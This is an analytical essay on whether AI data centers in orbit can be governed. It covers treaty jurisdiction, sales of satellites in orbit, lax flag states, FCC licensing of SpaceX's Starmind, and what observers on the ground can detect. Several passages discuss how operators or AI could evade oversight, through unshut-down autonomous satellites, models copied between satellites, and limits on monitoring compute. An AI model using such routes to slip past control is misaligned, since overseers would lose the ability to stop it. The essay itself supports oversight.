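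A European regulator would still have trouble enforcing its orders against an uncooperative operator in orbit, but it already has the same trouble with operators on the ground. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority demanded information from the Chinese chatbot provider DeepSeek and ordered it to suspend its service. DeepSeek had no presence in the European Union and did not cooperate. Giannoni-Crystal (2026) recounts in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* that the app disappeared from app stores but the website stayed up.

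### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

States usually claim jurisdiction over a data center because it is on their territory. They can also claim it by nationality, since a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, representing 48 percent of the total investment. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, but they suggest that the United States could regulate much foreign computing through American companies. Both the United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

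The operator's nationality matters more in orbit than on the ground. On the ground, the host country normally has more practical control than the operator's home country, because it can send in the police or cut off the electricity. A satellite has no host country. Its state of registry has a similar legal position but no one in orbit, so it has to work through the people who command the satellite. Those people work for the operator, and the government with power over the operator can freeze its accounts or prosecute its directors.

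UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) draws on answers from 46 countries and the European Space Agency. One official explained that their country used to regard the state with its "hand on the joystick" as the state of registry. The country has since changed its law and now looks for the state with authority over whoever holds the joystick.

Some laws apply regardless of territory or the operator's nationality. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply to a company with no European office if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior. Giannoni-Crystal argues it would probably also apply to any satellite on an EU member's register, much as it does to that member's ships. Even where the law applies, enforcing it against companies with no property in the EU is "very difficult, if not impossible", according to a 2024 report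 from the European Data Protection Board that she quotes.

Giannoni-Crystal expects privacy enforcement to remain feasible for now, because operators will have ground stations, assets or customers in some country. She warns that inter-satellite links could eventually let them cut those ties. The links would let an operator avoid ground stations in a particular country. But an operator that sells its services and buys its launches on Earth could only choose which governments have power over it, and would find it very hard to escape them all.

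### What the treaties do not make a state do

The Outer Space Treaty obliges a state to supervise its companies' space activities but doesn't specify what supervision involves. A government might check an operator's telemetry every day, or it might do nothing after issuing the license. No international body inspects how governments supervise, and the treaty sets no penalty for neglect. In 2004 the UN General Assembly recommended that states "consider" passing laws to authorize and supervise private space activities. Almost twenty years later, nearly two-thirds of the participants in UNOOSA's study had national space laws. The details of what regulators check are left to those laws.

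Even a conscientious government could satisfy Article VI while letting an operator run an AI system that other countries had banned. The article requires states to ensure that activities conform to the treaty, which has no rules about AI. The treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests. A government could request consultations if it expected another country's project to interfere harmfully with its own space activities. Article XII provides for visits to stations on the Moon but not to satellites in orbit.

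A harmed state can protest, impose sanctions, or sue if the other government has accepted a court's jurisdiction. But it can claim compensation under the Liability Convention only after damage has happened. A government that found even these obligations too heavy could withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

A state will therefore have authority over an ordinary commercial satellite, contrary to the first half of the premise. Whether it uses that authority depends on its politics. The law would help a state that wanted to shelter an operator, because Article VIII gives that state jurisdiction over the satellite, and other governments would need its consent or some other legal justification to intervene.

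### A satellite sold in orbit

Companies often sell satellites that are already in space. The original launching states remain permanently liable for them, under the rule "once a launching state, always a launching state". Via Satellite's *Satellite Sales and International Liability* (2012) reports one speaker's view that this liability gives launching states a reason to block sales to foreigners, but finds little sign that they do.

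In 2013 South Korea tried to undo the sale of a satellite. The telephone company KT had sold Koreasat-3 to ABS, which Mondaq's *New York Federal Court Confirms Arbitration Award* describes as a Bermuda company based in Hong Kong. KT was to keep operating the satellite for a fee. The government declared the sale void because KT had not obtained a permit under the Foreign Trade Act. It also canceled KT's right to the satellite's frequencies and told the company to restore the satellite to its original operating condition. But ABS reportedly took command of the satellite that year, moved it a tenth of a degree (about 74 kilometers) along its orbit, and renamed it ABS-7, according to Advanced Television's *ABS in legal row over South Korea satellite* (2017).

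Arbitrators in New York found that ABS had owned the satellite since 2011. Global Arbitration News' *U.S. District Court Confirms Arbitration Award* (2018) gives one of their reasons: Korean officials had not asked for a permit when KT sold ABS two earlier satellites. American courts enforced the decision, and KT took the case to the US Supreme Court in December 2019, as Garrigues' *International Arbitration Newsletter* (2020) reports. The Korean government had power over KT throughout, but a foreign company now commanded the satellite.

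After such a sale, the buyer's government should supervise the new operator under Article VI, but it can't formally become the state of registry unless it was also a launching state. Some governments have ignored this restriction. A Swedish buyer acquired the British satellite Marcopolo-1 in 1996, and Sweden registered it three years later despite having no part in the launch, according to *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit* (2021).

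States arrange satellite transfers informally, with no binding international procedure, according to CMS's *One of the Issues of Commercial Significance*. A 2007 General Assembly resolution recommends only that the state of registry "could" tell the UN the date of the change and the name of the new operator. One government told UNOOSA that a transfer had taken it by surprise. Dasgupta warns in a McGill University thesis that a state may be left with legal jurisdiction over a satellite, and liability for it, after losing actual control. An orbital data center could pass this way to an owner under much weaker AI rules, without a new launch. The seller's government has its best chance to prevent that before it approves the sale.

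### A company that picks a lax state

Shipowners have long sought lenient rules by registering vessels in countries they have little to do with, a practice critics call using a flag of convenience. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments rarely insist on one. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that operators of orbital data centers might seek out lenient governments in the same way, and it wants Congress to prevent this.

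Suppose an American AI company sets up a subsidiary in a small country with a space register and no AI law. That country would be responsible for supervising the subsidiary and probably for registering its satellites. This would be harder to arrange than changing a ship's flag. The country would have to be a launching state, and unless it had its own rockets, another government would also become liable by providing the launch site. A country that builds a ship takes on no such risk. UNOOSA found that governments with launch sites, and some launch companies, want to know who will register a satellite before they agree to launch it. But the liability they fear comes from crashes and collisions, so they have less reason to ask what AI model the satellite will run. The United States could still regulate the parent company and its American staff.

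At sea, port-state control lets countries inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and detain the dangerous ones. An orbital data center never comes into port, but its operator may want foreign customers and radio frequencies. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (2026) describes proposals to make access to national markets depend on an operator's compliance, as a counterpart to inspection in port. The current draft of the EU Space Act contains a similar condition. According to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, it would let primary providers supply space-based data in the EU only if the data came from satellites on the Union's register. The draft does not deal specifically with orbital data centers, and its wording may change.

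Space law doesn't stop a government from competing for operators by offering weak AI rules, as long as it authorizes and supervises those operators in some way. The space treaties don't even mention a genuine link between an operator and the government that authorizes it. The main defense is then for other countries to restrict access to their markets, but this doesn't work against an operator that doesn't need those markets, such as one whose only customer is the government sheltering it.

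### An unregistered satellite

By November 2023, UNOOSA had registrations for 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites ever launched, leaving about one in twelve unregistered. Some governments told the office that they had expected another launching state to register the satellite, or that the operator had not yet sent the details. Others had not joined the Registration Convention, or thought that student satellites didn't need to be registered. The convention's deadline is "as soon as practicable", which governments have interpreted as anything from days to years. Some treat military satellites as "deniable" and think they need not register them, although the convention does not exempt them.

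An unregistered satellite still has launching states, which are liable for the damage it does, and the operator's home state still has to supervise it under Article VI. But it has no state of registry, and jurisdiction under Article VIII depends on an entry in a state's register. The Netherlands faced this problem with two communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, which a Dutch company took over after other firms had launched and positioned them. The Dutch government denied that it was either a launching state or the state of registry. One government in UNOOSA's study accepts responsibility for its companies' satellites under Article VI but does not register them if it wasn't a launching state.

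Governments with launch sites sometimes register a foreign satellite that would otherwise go unregistered, as "a registration of last resort". If no government registers it, other countries may not know which one to complain to. The Registration Convention requires states with tracking stations to help another state identify an object that has harmed it or may be dangerous. Tracking might show where the rocket came from, but not who now controls the satellite.

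### A model sent up from another country

Suppose a French company uploads an AI model to an American operator's US-registered satellite. In *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, LaRivee and Petit (2026) see a gap in the space treaties, which assign responsibility for objects that states launch. "But space data is not launched," they write. They fear that orbit could become a tax haven for data.

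The paper is right that space law has no rules about who owns data, but contracts and national law would still apply to the two companies. The gap in control over data is smaller than the paper suggests. The Registration Convention counts component parts as part of a space object, so American jurisdiction covers the chips, and authority over a computer normally includes authority over what runs on it. A government can order a data center on its soil to delete a file that came from abroad, and the United States could give the same order to the satellite's operator. France could regulate its own company and the upload, which took place on French soil.

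It is unclear whether sending a model to a satellite counts as exporting it. Joseph Yaffe's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives the example of an American bank that puts its fraud-detection model on a satellite, which then passes over a country under US sanctions. Yaffe says that under a cautious reading of current rules, the bank has "maybe" exported something. He proposes treating an American-licensed satellite as American soil for privacy and export control. Foreign data laws would apply only at ground stations, and operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

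The proposal would make compliance much simpler but would weaken laws such as the GDPR, which protect people in Europe wherever a company processes their data. Yaffe is chief operating officer and chief legal officer of Aetherflux, a company that plans to put AI chips in orbit, so he has an interest in the result.

The treaty also leaves open whether renting time on someone else's satellite is a "national activity" in space under Article VI. If it is, France has to authorize and supervise its company's use of the satellite; otherwise, only the United States does. A model need not stay on the satellite where its owner put it. It could be copied over an inter-satellite link within minutes to a satellite on a third country's register, and that country would then have jurisdiction over the new copy. No space treaty requires anyone to record such a transfer.

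### An AI that outlives its operator

Zhejiang Lab already has a satellite on which an AI model manages tasks and issues instructions. If the operator of a commercial version went bankrupt, a court could wind up the company without finding a buyer. If the last engineer then left without shutting the satellite down, the AI could keep pointing the solar panels at the Sun and running its programs.

The state of registry would still have jurisdiction, because Article VIII doesn't depend on the operator's survival. The launching states would still be liable. The satellite might also still have an owner. In English law, for example, the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown, so the British government could end up owning an orbital data center.

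If the satellite fell on a town, the launching states would have to pay even if nobody was at fault. Compensation for a collision in orbit would be harder to get, because the claimant would have to prove fault by the launching state or by "persons for whom it is responsible". No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so a bad decision by the AI alone might not be enough. The claimant could argue that the state was itself at fault for letting the company close without a plan to switch off the satellite. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in space, describes the choice between blaming the state, the operator, the developer or the AI itself as a new legal question. Past accidents offer little guidance. When a dead Russian satellite, Kosmos 2251, collided with a working American one, Iridium 33, in 2009, neither government brought a claim under the convention.

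Article VI also becomes awkward to apply, because it requires states to supervise "non-governmental entities" and the entity no longer exists. The more sensible reading is that a state that authorized the satellite stays responsible until the satellite stops working. Otherwise, any operator could end its government's duties by dissolving itself. But the treaty contains no explicit duty to shut the satellite down. The UN's non-binding debris guidelines recommend draining a satellite's stored energy and removing it from low orbit when its mission is over. The state of registry could appoint another company to take over, but that company would still need a way to command the satellite.

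## What regulators check before and after launch

A state's authority over a satellite is of little use unless an agency examines the satellite and can refuse permission. The United States is the best place to see whether this happens. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies that plan orbital data centers, five of them American.

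### Who licenses what in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that connect commercial satellites to the ground. It does this mainly to stop operators from interfering with one another's signals, but applicants must also explain how they will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites. Congress has never given the FCC a clear mandate over debris, and senior members of the House science committee objected when the FCC tightened its disposal rules in 2022.

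The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries. American companies need its license even when they launch from another country. The FAA also reviews the payload, except for anything the FCC already regulates. If a payload needs no other agency's license, the FAA can stop the launch on grounds of public safety, national security or foreign policy. A third agency, NOAA, licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth.

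No agency is clearly responsible for licensing most other things a company might do in orbit. In June 2023 the startup Varda launched a capsule that made crystals of an HIV drug. No agency had to approve the manufacturing itself. The FAA had licensed the launch but not the return, and it turned down Varda's first request to land, so the capsule stayed in orbit with the finished crystals until February 2024.

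The agencies can punish companies after launch, though the fines are small. In 2017 the FCC refused to license four satellites built by the Californian startup Swarm because they were so small that radar might lose track of them. Swarm sent them up on an Indian rocket anyway. The FCC fined Swarm $900,000, but the company had a stronger reason to cooperate, since it needed a license for the 150 satellites it wanted to launch next. In 2023 the FCC issued its first debris fine, charging the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite too close to geostationary orbit.

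### The gap in mission authorization

Space lawyers call the missing permission "mission authorization". The United States has stretched existing licenses to cover new kinds of activity so that it can meet its treaty duty to supervise them. In November 2023 a House committee approved a bill to make the Commerce Department responsible for mission authorization, while the Biden administration proposed dividing the responsibility between Commerce and Transportation. Neither plan became law.

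President Trump returned to the problem in August 2025 with Executive Order 14335, which gave the Commerce Department 150 days, until January 2026, to propose a way to authorize missions that existing rules do not clearly cover. An executive order cannot create a licensing power that Congress has not granted, so Commerce could design a process but would need a statute to make companies use it. It is still unsettled who licenses activity in orbit, and the radio regulator has issued the largest approval of a new space activity since the order.

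The executive order was meant to speed up approvals. It also directed the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to cut back environmental reviews of launches. A mission authorization process would still be the natural place to ask what an orbital data center will run and who can shut it down, because the existing agencies have no particular reason to ask.

### SpaceX's application

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites, about 60 times as many as everyone had launched by late 2023. The FCC accepted the application for filing five days later. SpaceX had described its plan in terms of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. The FCC explained in a footnote to its notice that a Type II civilization can use the entire energy output of its star.

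According to the FCC's summary, SpaceX's proposed satellites would communicate mainly by laser, with each other and possibly with its existing Starlink satellites. SpaceX also asked to use two radio frequency bands and to operate at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers.

The opponents included the American Astronomical Society and two rival satellite companies, Amazon and Viasat. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) lists their concerns as debris, collisions and harm to astronomy. The two companies also had commercial reasons to object, but this doesn't make the risk of collisions less real. SpaceX replied in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

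The Secure World Foundation, which had less of a stake in the outcome, called the applications from SpaceX and others "a qualitative shift in the scale of proposed satellite constellation operations" in comments that Smith quotes. It wanted the FCC to look beyond radio interference to the effects of more frequent launches and of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and to the constellations' combined effect on astronomy. It also mentioned "governance considerations", but even the broad review it asked for would have covered the satellites' physical effects and not the AI they carried.

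### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved part of the application on November 25, 2026 (order DA 26-1273) and deferred the rest. It allowed six orbital shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, about half the height SpaceX had asked for. The deadlines below come from the order. The last column assumes that each satellite's computers draw 175 kilowatts, SpaceX's planned average.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing power |
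|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 175 kilowatts |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 gigawatts |

Deployment deadlines stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use. SpaceX's deadlines are generous at first, allowing seven years to deploy a single satellite, and then become very demanding. The FCC has usually required companies to deploy half of a constellation's satellites within six years and the rest within nine. SpaceX's 15-year license begins only when the company certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

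SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command. It must accept interference from other operators and stop transmitting immediately if it causes documented harmful interference. It requested 18.3 to 19.3 gigahertz for downlinks and received the upper half of that range.

The FCC's authority over Starmind comes from radio law, but lasers, which the FCC does not license, will carry nearly all of the constellation's traffic. An operator that gave up radio might not need an FCC license. Few operators would want to give it up, because a satellite that doesn't know which way it is pointing can't aim a laser, and radio may then be the only way to reach it. An operator without radio would also have to satisfy the FAA, whose power to stop a payload is broadest when no other agency licenses it.

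SpaceX still needs FCC approval of its disposal plans for the four of its six shells that are above 600 kilometers, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Air drag usually brings a dead satellite down from 500 kilometers within several years, but from 1,000 kilometers it can take centuries. The FCC deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption that would let it dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere. Its ruling on the request could matter for control as well as debris, because retired computers parked in a higher orbit would remain in space, where someone might conceivably revive them.

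SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year. Its Starlink reports, which follow a similar timetable, cover failed satellites, disposals and maneuvers to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites made nearly 50,000 such maneuvers in the six months to May 2024. A regulator can learn a good deal from these reports about how well a company flies its satellites, but nothing about what the computers are doing.

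### The AI on board

None of the conditions that Smith, CircleID or EconoTimes describe concerns the AI that the satellites will run. They don't limit the size of the models or the choice of customers, or require SpaceX to show that it can stop a model while the satellite keeps flying. Such conditions would be surprising in a radio license, but AI was one of the FCC's main reasons for granting this one. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America’s lead in Super Intelligence".

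The FCC might have grounds to ask about an AI model that steers a satellite, as one does on the Chinese satellite launched in July. The model's mistakes could cause collisions, and the FCC already expects applicants to show that they can avoid those. The agency would not have these grounds to ask about a chatbot with no connection to the thrusters.

Regulators treat data centers on the ground much as they treat those in orbit. A county that approves one asks about noise, water and power lines, but not which models it will run. Governments that regulate AI generally regulate the companies that develop or sell it. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, imposed duties on developers wherever their computers were. An American lab would not escape such a law by moving its models to orbit, but it could escape rules that depend on access to a building, such as an inspector's right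 to enter, unless lawmakers wrote an equivalent for satellites.

### Environmental law and the limits of a statute

The environmental dispute over Starmind tests what it means to say that a law does not apply in space. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before making major decisions. The FCC approved Starmind without such a study. Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) quotes Tim Whitehouse of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility calling the approval "reckless" and reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the FCC of ignoring the law.

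Eight weeks earlier, on September 30, the FCC had voted to exempt satellite licensing from these reviews (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) describes the vote as part of a wider deregulation campaign. Smith reports that the FCC said in the Starmind order that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

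SpaceX argues that environmental review law does not cover operations in space. The statute gives this some support, because in 2023 Congress excluded decisions with "effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". But the word "entirely" means that any effect within US jurisdiction would make the exclusion inapplicable. If satellites last five years, a constellation of a million would send about 550 into the atmosphere every day, and some of the resulting metal particles would drift over the United States. People there would also see the satellites in the night sky. On the wording alone, the opponents seem to have the better argument.

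*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn Starmind's license. FCC staff issued the order under delegated authority, as the "DA" in its number indicates, so opponents would normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before going to court. They may still lose. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to license 7,500 Starlink satellites without an environmental assessment, though Starmind would be more than 130 times as large, which may make a difference.

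Even if SpaceX is right, the United States would still have jurisdiction over Starmind. Congress would only have chosen not to require one kind of study for one kind of decision, and it could change that. It has already extended other laws to orbit. Since 1990, American patent law has treated an invention used on a spacecraft under American jurisdiction as if it were used in the United States, with a few exceptions. Federal criminal law also covers certain crimes aboard spacecraft on the American register. Congress could similarly require operators of American satellites to keep records of the AI they run, or to prove that they can shut it down.

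The FCC's remark about its own jurisdiction is similarly narrow. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so a subject can be outside the FCC's authority but well within the country's. In a statement after the decision, the American Astronomical Society urged the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency could. People worried about AI in orbit are in the same position. The second premise is wrong if it means that American law cannot govern these machines, but it is right that no American space regulator currently checks the AI they carry.

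### Europe and China

The European Commission's Space Act, proposed in June 2025, is still a proposal. It would set common rules on collision avoidance, cybersecurity and environmental impact, including for foreign operators that serve European customers. The EU regulates AI separately, under the AI Act, which can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. The AI Act could therefore cover answers from a model on a satellite that no European space regulator had examined.

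China has regulated space mostly through ministry rules instead of a general space statute. Since 2002, companies have needed a permit from the defense industry regulator for civil launches, and the industry ministry assigns radio frequencies. Another agency, the Cyberspace Administration, regulates chatbots open to the public. As in the United States and Europe, the officials who approve satellites don't regulate AI. But the Chinese government also has close ties to the developers. Zhejiang Lab, which runs the Three-Body constellation, is backed by its provincial government, so officials could find out what its satellites run without a license condition requiring disclosure, but foreign governments would have to rely on what those officials told them.

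The FCC's approval process gives other countries little say over satellites that may affect them. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canadian companies can file comments with the FCC, and their government can ask Washington for consultations, but the United States makes the decision.

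### Fewer regulators with more power

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that moving data centers to orbit would shift leverage from many local governments to a few federal regulators and launch sites. On the ground, a developer may need zoning approval from a county, permission for a power line from a state and a contract with a local utility. The county, state and utility can each delay the project or bargain over it, but none of them has a say over a satellite.

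The remaining regulators could limit Starmind's size by limiting launches. SpaceX is now permitted 145 Starship flights a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, a 175-kilowatt satellite weighs about 7.2 tonnes, so one Starship could carry about 20. Even if every permitted flight carried only these satellites, SpaceX could launch about 3,000 a year and would need more than three decades to launch the 100,000 that the FCC expects by 2035. Starmind can't come close to its licensed size unless the government allows many more launches. Environmental review also applies to launches, whatever the courts decide about operations in orbit.

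SpaceX couldn't avoid these limits just by building a launch site abroad, because it would still need an FAA license and separate permission to export rocket technology. This is an advantage for someone who wants AI to stay under government control. A federal agency that stopped Starship would stop Starmind's growth everywhere, whereas a company blocked from building a data center on the ground can look for another county.

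The disadvantage is that oversight then depends on one government's willingness to act. A company can't win over all local officials at once, because they answer to different voters and often belong to different parties. But a friendly president can appoint the heads of every relevant federal agency, and this administration has told its agencies to make launches easier. Local government may not check the company even at the launch sites. The Texas site is in the city of Starbase, which residents, most of them SpaceX employees or their relatives, voted to create in 2025.

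For AI oversight, the loss of local leverage is smaller than it looks. Counties have used their power to protect water supplies and electricity bills. They lack the expertise to judge a model, and they usually lack the authority too, so their vetoes slow AI down without making it safer. Most data centers will still be on the ground in 2030, and local governments will keep all their current leverage over those.

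### One company with rockets, satellites and an AI lab

SpaceX has owned Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, since February 2026, so it has both the rockets to launch the new satellites and a lab that could run its own models on them. Besides raising rivals' costs, this could weaken oversight. When a lab rents its computers, their owner can cut it off. If the lab also had to buy launches from an independent company, that company could refuse to send up more hardware after a serious accident. At SpaceX, the same management would make all of these decisions.

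The government also depends on the company it is supposed to supervise. In June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the capsule NASA uses to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk took this back within hours. A regulator that knows its government needs a company's rockets may hesitate to ground them, even when it has good reason to.

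SpaceX's size arguably makes it easier to oversee. It needs licenses from at least two agencies, and because its shares trade on the stock market, it must also disclose serious risks to investors. A government that wanted to know what was running in orbit could ask one company, which would be much easier than getting the same information from dozens of small operators in different countries.

Competition may also reduce the problem. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' plans for orbital data centers, and Blue Origin has its own large rocket. But SpaceX is probably far enough ahead in rockets to launch the first large constellation.

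I think the government's dependence on the rockets is the more serious worry, because grounding them is the strongest penalty available and the one the government would find hardest to use.

Conditions written into the Starmind license would be easier to enforce, because the FCC could suspend new data-center satellites without stopping the rockets from carrying astronauts and military payloads.

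## What can be observed of a computer in orbit

A condition in a satellite license does little if the regulator can't tell whether the operator is obeying it. The third premise is that outsiders could neither watch nor stop computers in orbit. Watching one means knowing where it is, how much it can compute and what it is computing. Observers on the ground can locate a satellite almost exactly. They can also estimate its electrical power, which limits how much it can compute, to within a factor of about two, but they can learn very little about what it is computing.

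### Finding the satellite

A tracking radar times the echoes of its pulses to measure a satellite's distance, and the change in the echoes' frequency shows how fast the satellite is approaching or receding. A few minutes of measurements during one pass are enough to estimate a rough orbit. Gravity determines most of the satellite's later motion, so the radar's operators can predict the following passes and refine their estimate each time. The US Space Force tracks objects in low Earth orbit down to about 10 centimeters across. Russia and China have their own networks, and the American company LeoLabs sells tracking data.

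Data centers would be among the easiest objects to find. A Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 meters wide, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) uses company filings to predict how such satellites would look from the ground. It uses an area of 800 square meters for SpaceX's design, including the radiators. A sketch from another company, Cowboy Space, implies about 4,800 square meters of solar panels alone, more than twice as much as on the International Space Station. By the paper's formula, a half-lit satellite of 800 square meters would have a magnitude of about 1 from 1,000 kilometers away, as bright as the brighter stars. (Higher magnitudes are fainter, and the naked eye can see to about 6.) Astronomers want operators to dim their satellites to magnitude 7 or fainter,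 but anyone with binoculars could still see a satellite of magnitude 7.

A satellite is normally visible to telescopes only when it is in sunlight and the sky behind it is dark. For a dawn-dusk orbit, that mostly means the hours around six in the morning and evening. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) suggests that astronomers could see the largest satellites by moonlight, potentially all night. Radar works at any hour and through cloud.

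Firing a satellite's thrusters between observations would not hide it for long. A small push makes the satellite arrive early or late for its next pass but leaves it close to its old path. Turning the orbit's plane by one degree takes a velocity change of about 130 meters per second, which would be enough to raise the satellite by more than 200 kilometers. A satellite that left a dawn-dusk orbit would also lose its near-constant sunlight, so observers know where to look. In 1990 the space shuttle Atlantis released a secret American satellite that was reportedly designed to be hard to see, and amateur observers were tracking it before the end of the year. A data center would be harder to hide because it needs large panels facing the Sun.

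Satellites in a large fleet are harder to tell apart. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of data-center satellites would be climbing to their working orbits or descending from them at any time, and that about 1 percent would fail in orbit, as with Starlink. In a constellation of a million, about 70,000 satellites would be in transit and about 10,000 would fail. Trackers would still see each object but might lose track of which satellite it was, especially if the operator stopped publishing positions.

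Data centers on Earth can be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce an AI treaty, concludes that satellite photographs reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the test it relies on, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside, but in orbit they would need solar panels larger than a tennis court.

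### Estimating how much it can compute

Observers can measure a satellite's solar panels, which limit its power. A satellite 70 meters wide and 500 kilometers away looks nearly as wide as Jupiter does from Earth, so a good telescope can make out its shape. Radar can also produce images. In 2018, German radar images of the Chinese space station Tiangong-1 showed its solar panels as it fell. Size is easier to estimate from brightness. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) assumes that brightness rises in proportion to area, but a change of coating or angle would make the estimate inaccurate.

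Forethought gives 257 square meters as the panel area of a Starlink V3 satellite. The estimate multiplies this area by the strength of sunlight, the share of it that the solar cells convert and the share that remains after losses from wiring, heat and gaps between cells:

257 m² × 1,361 W/m² × 0.20 × 0.72 ≈ 50,000 watts

This power is enough for about 70 H100s at 700 watts each. A data center on Earth needs closer to a kilowatt per chip when the rest of the server is included, which would reduce the number to about 50.

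The formula is uncertain. Forethought chose the loss factor to match the satellite's stated power of 50.4 kilowatts, so the agreement is not an independent test. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gets 100 kilowatts from nearly the same area by assuming cells that convert 30 percent of sunlight and leaving out the losses. Forethought's figures give 196 watts per square meter, and van Berkel's give 400. SpaceX's plans for Starmind fall between the two, with an average of 175 kilowatts from 800 square meters, or 219 watts per square meter. The panels must produce more than that per square meter because the 800 square meters include the radiators.

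An observer who doesn't know what cells a satellite uses can still put an upper limit on its electrical power. The best space cells convert about a third of sunlight into electricity, so a satellite with 257 square meters of cells could have at most about 115 kilowatts, unless it also carried a nuclear reactor. Computing power is harder to estimate, because the observer would also need to know roughly which chips were on board. Forethought expects new chips to do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years.

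The radiators give off nearly all of a satellite's power as infrared light. Van Berkel calls 100 kilowatts of this a "major headache for infrared astronomy", and Boley and colleagues point out that the glow continues when a satellite passes into the Earth's shadow. An observer could also use the glow to tell whether the computers are running. When the chips are idle, sunlight that would have become electricity warms the solar panels instead. The radiators cool, but the satellite's total heat hardly changes, so the observer would have to measure the radiators separately from the panels. Google's one-kilowatt prototype is too small to show whether this works in practice.

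Measuring the temperature of a satellite's radiators remotely, if it works, could be useful for a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off AI chips whose use nobody can verify, with inspections or other approved methods to confirm that the chips stayed off. Inspectors can't visit a satellite, but cold radiators would be good evidence that it wasn't doing much computing.

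Computing capacity is easier to conceal on the ground than in orbit. A large, steady power demand could come from a data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter, and an operator can add chips without changing the outside of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a fuller search, and that a determined operator could perhaps hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hiding that many chips in orbit would mean hiding hundreds or thousands of satellites.

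### Seeing what it is computing

A chip's power use can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 and trained a classifier to recognize the patterns. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. Training was especially easy to recognize because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data center, using a simulated meter outside the chips.

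Neither method would work on a satellite from a distance. A satellite makes its own electricity, so no utility meters its supply. Its heat is a poor substitute because some of the useful patterns in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements change thousands of times a second, while a radiator takes minutes to warm or cool.

Intercepting the satellite's communications would be nearly as hard. The laser in Google's example would light a circle only about 10 meters in radius from 550 kilometers up. An eavesdropper would need to place a receiver inside that circle and then break the encryption. Satellites also leak some radio noise. Van Berkel describes how the LOFAR radio telescope picked it up from three Starlink satellites, but such noise mainly shows that electronics are switched on.

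Outsiders depend on the operator's records. Jones Walker writes in the National Law Review that security assessments of orbital data centers rely entirely on remote analysis and operators' statements, and warns companies that standard audit rights are practically unenforceable if they assume access to the hardware. It also says that nobody can observe operations in real time, which is too strong, because inter-satellite links can carry telemetry continuously and a government with power over the operator could demand a live copy. The government would still have to trust the software that produced the telemetry.

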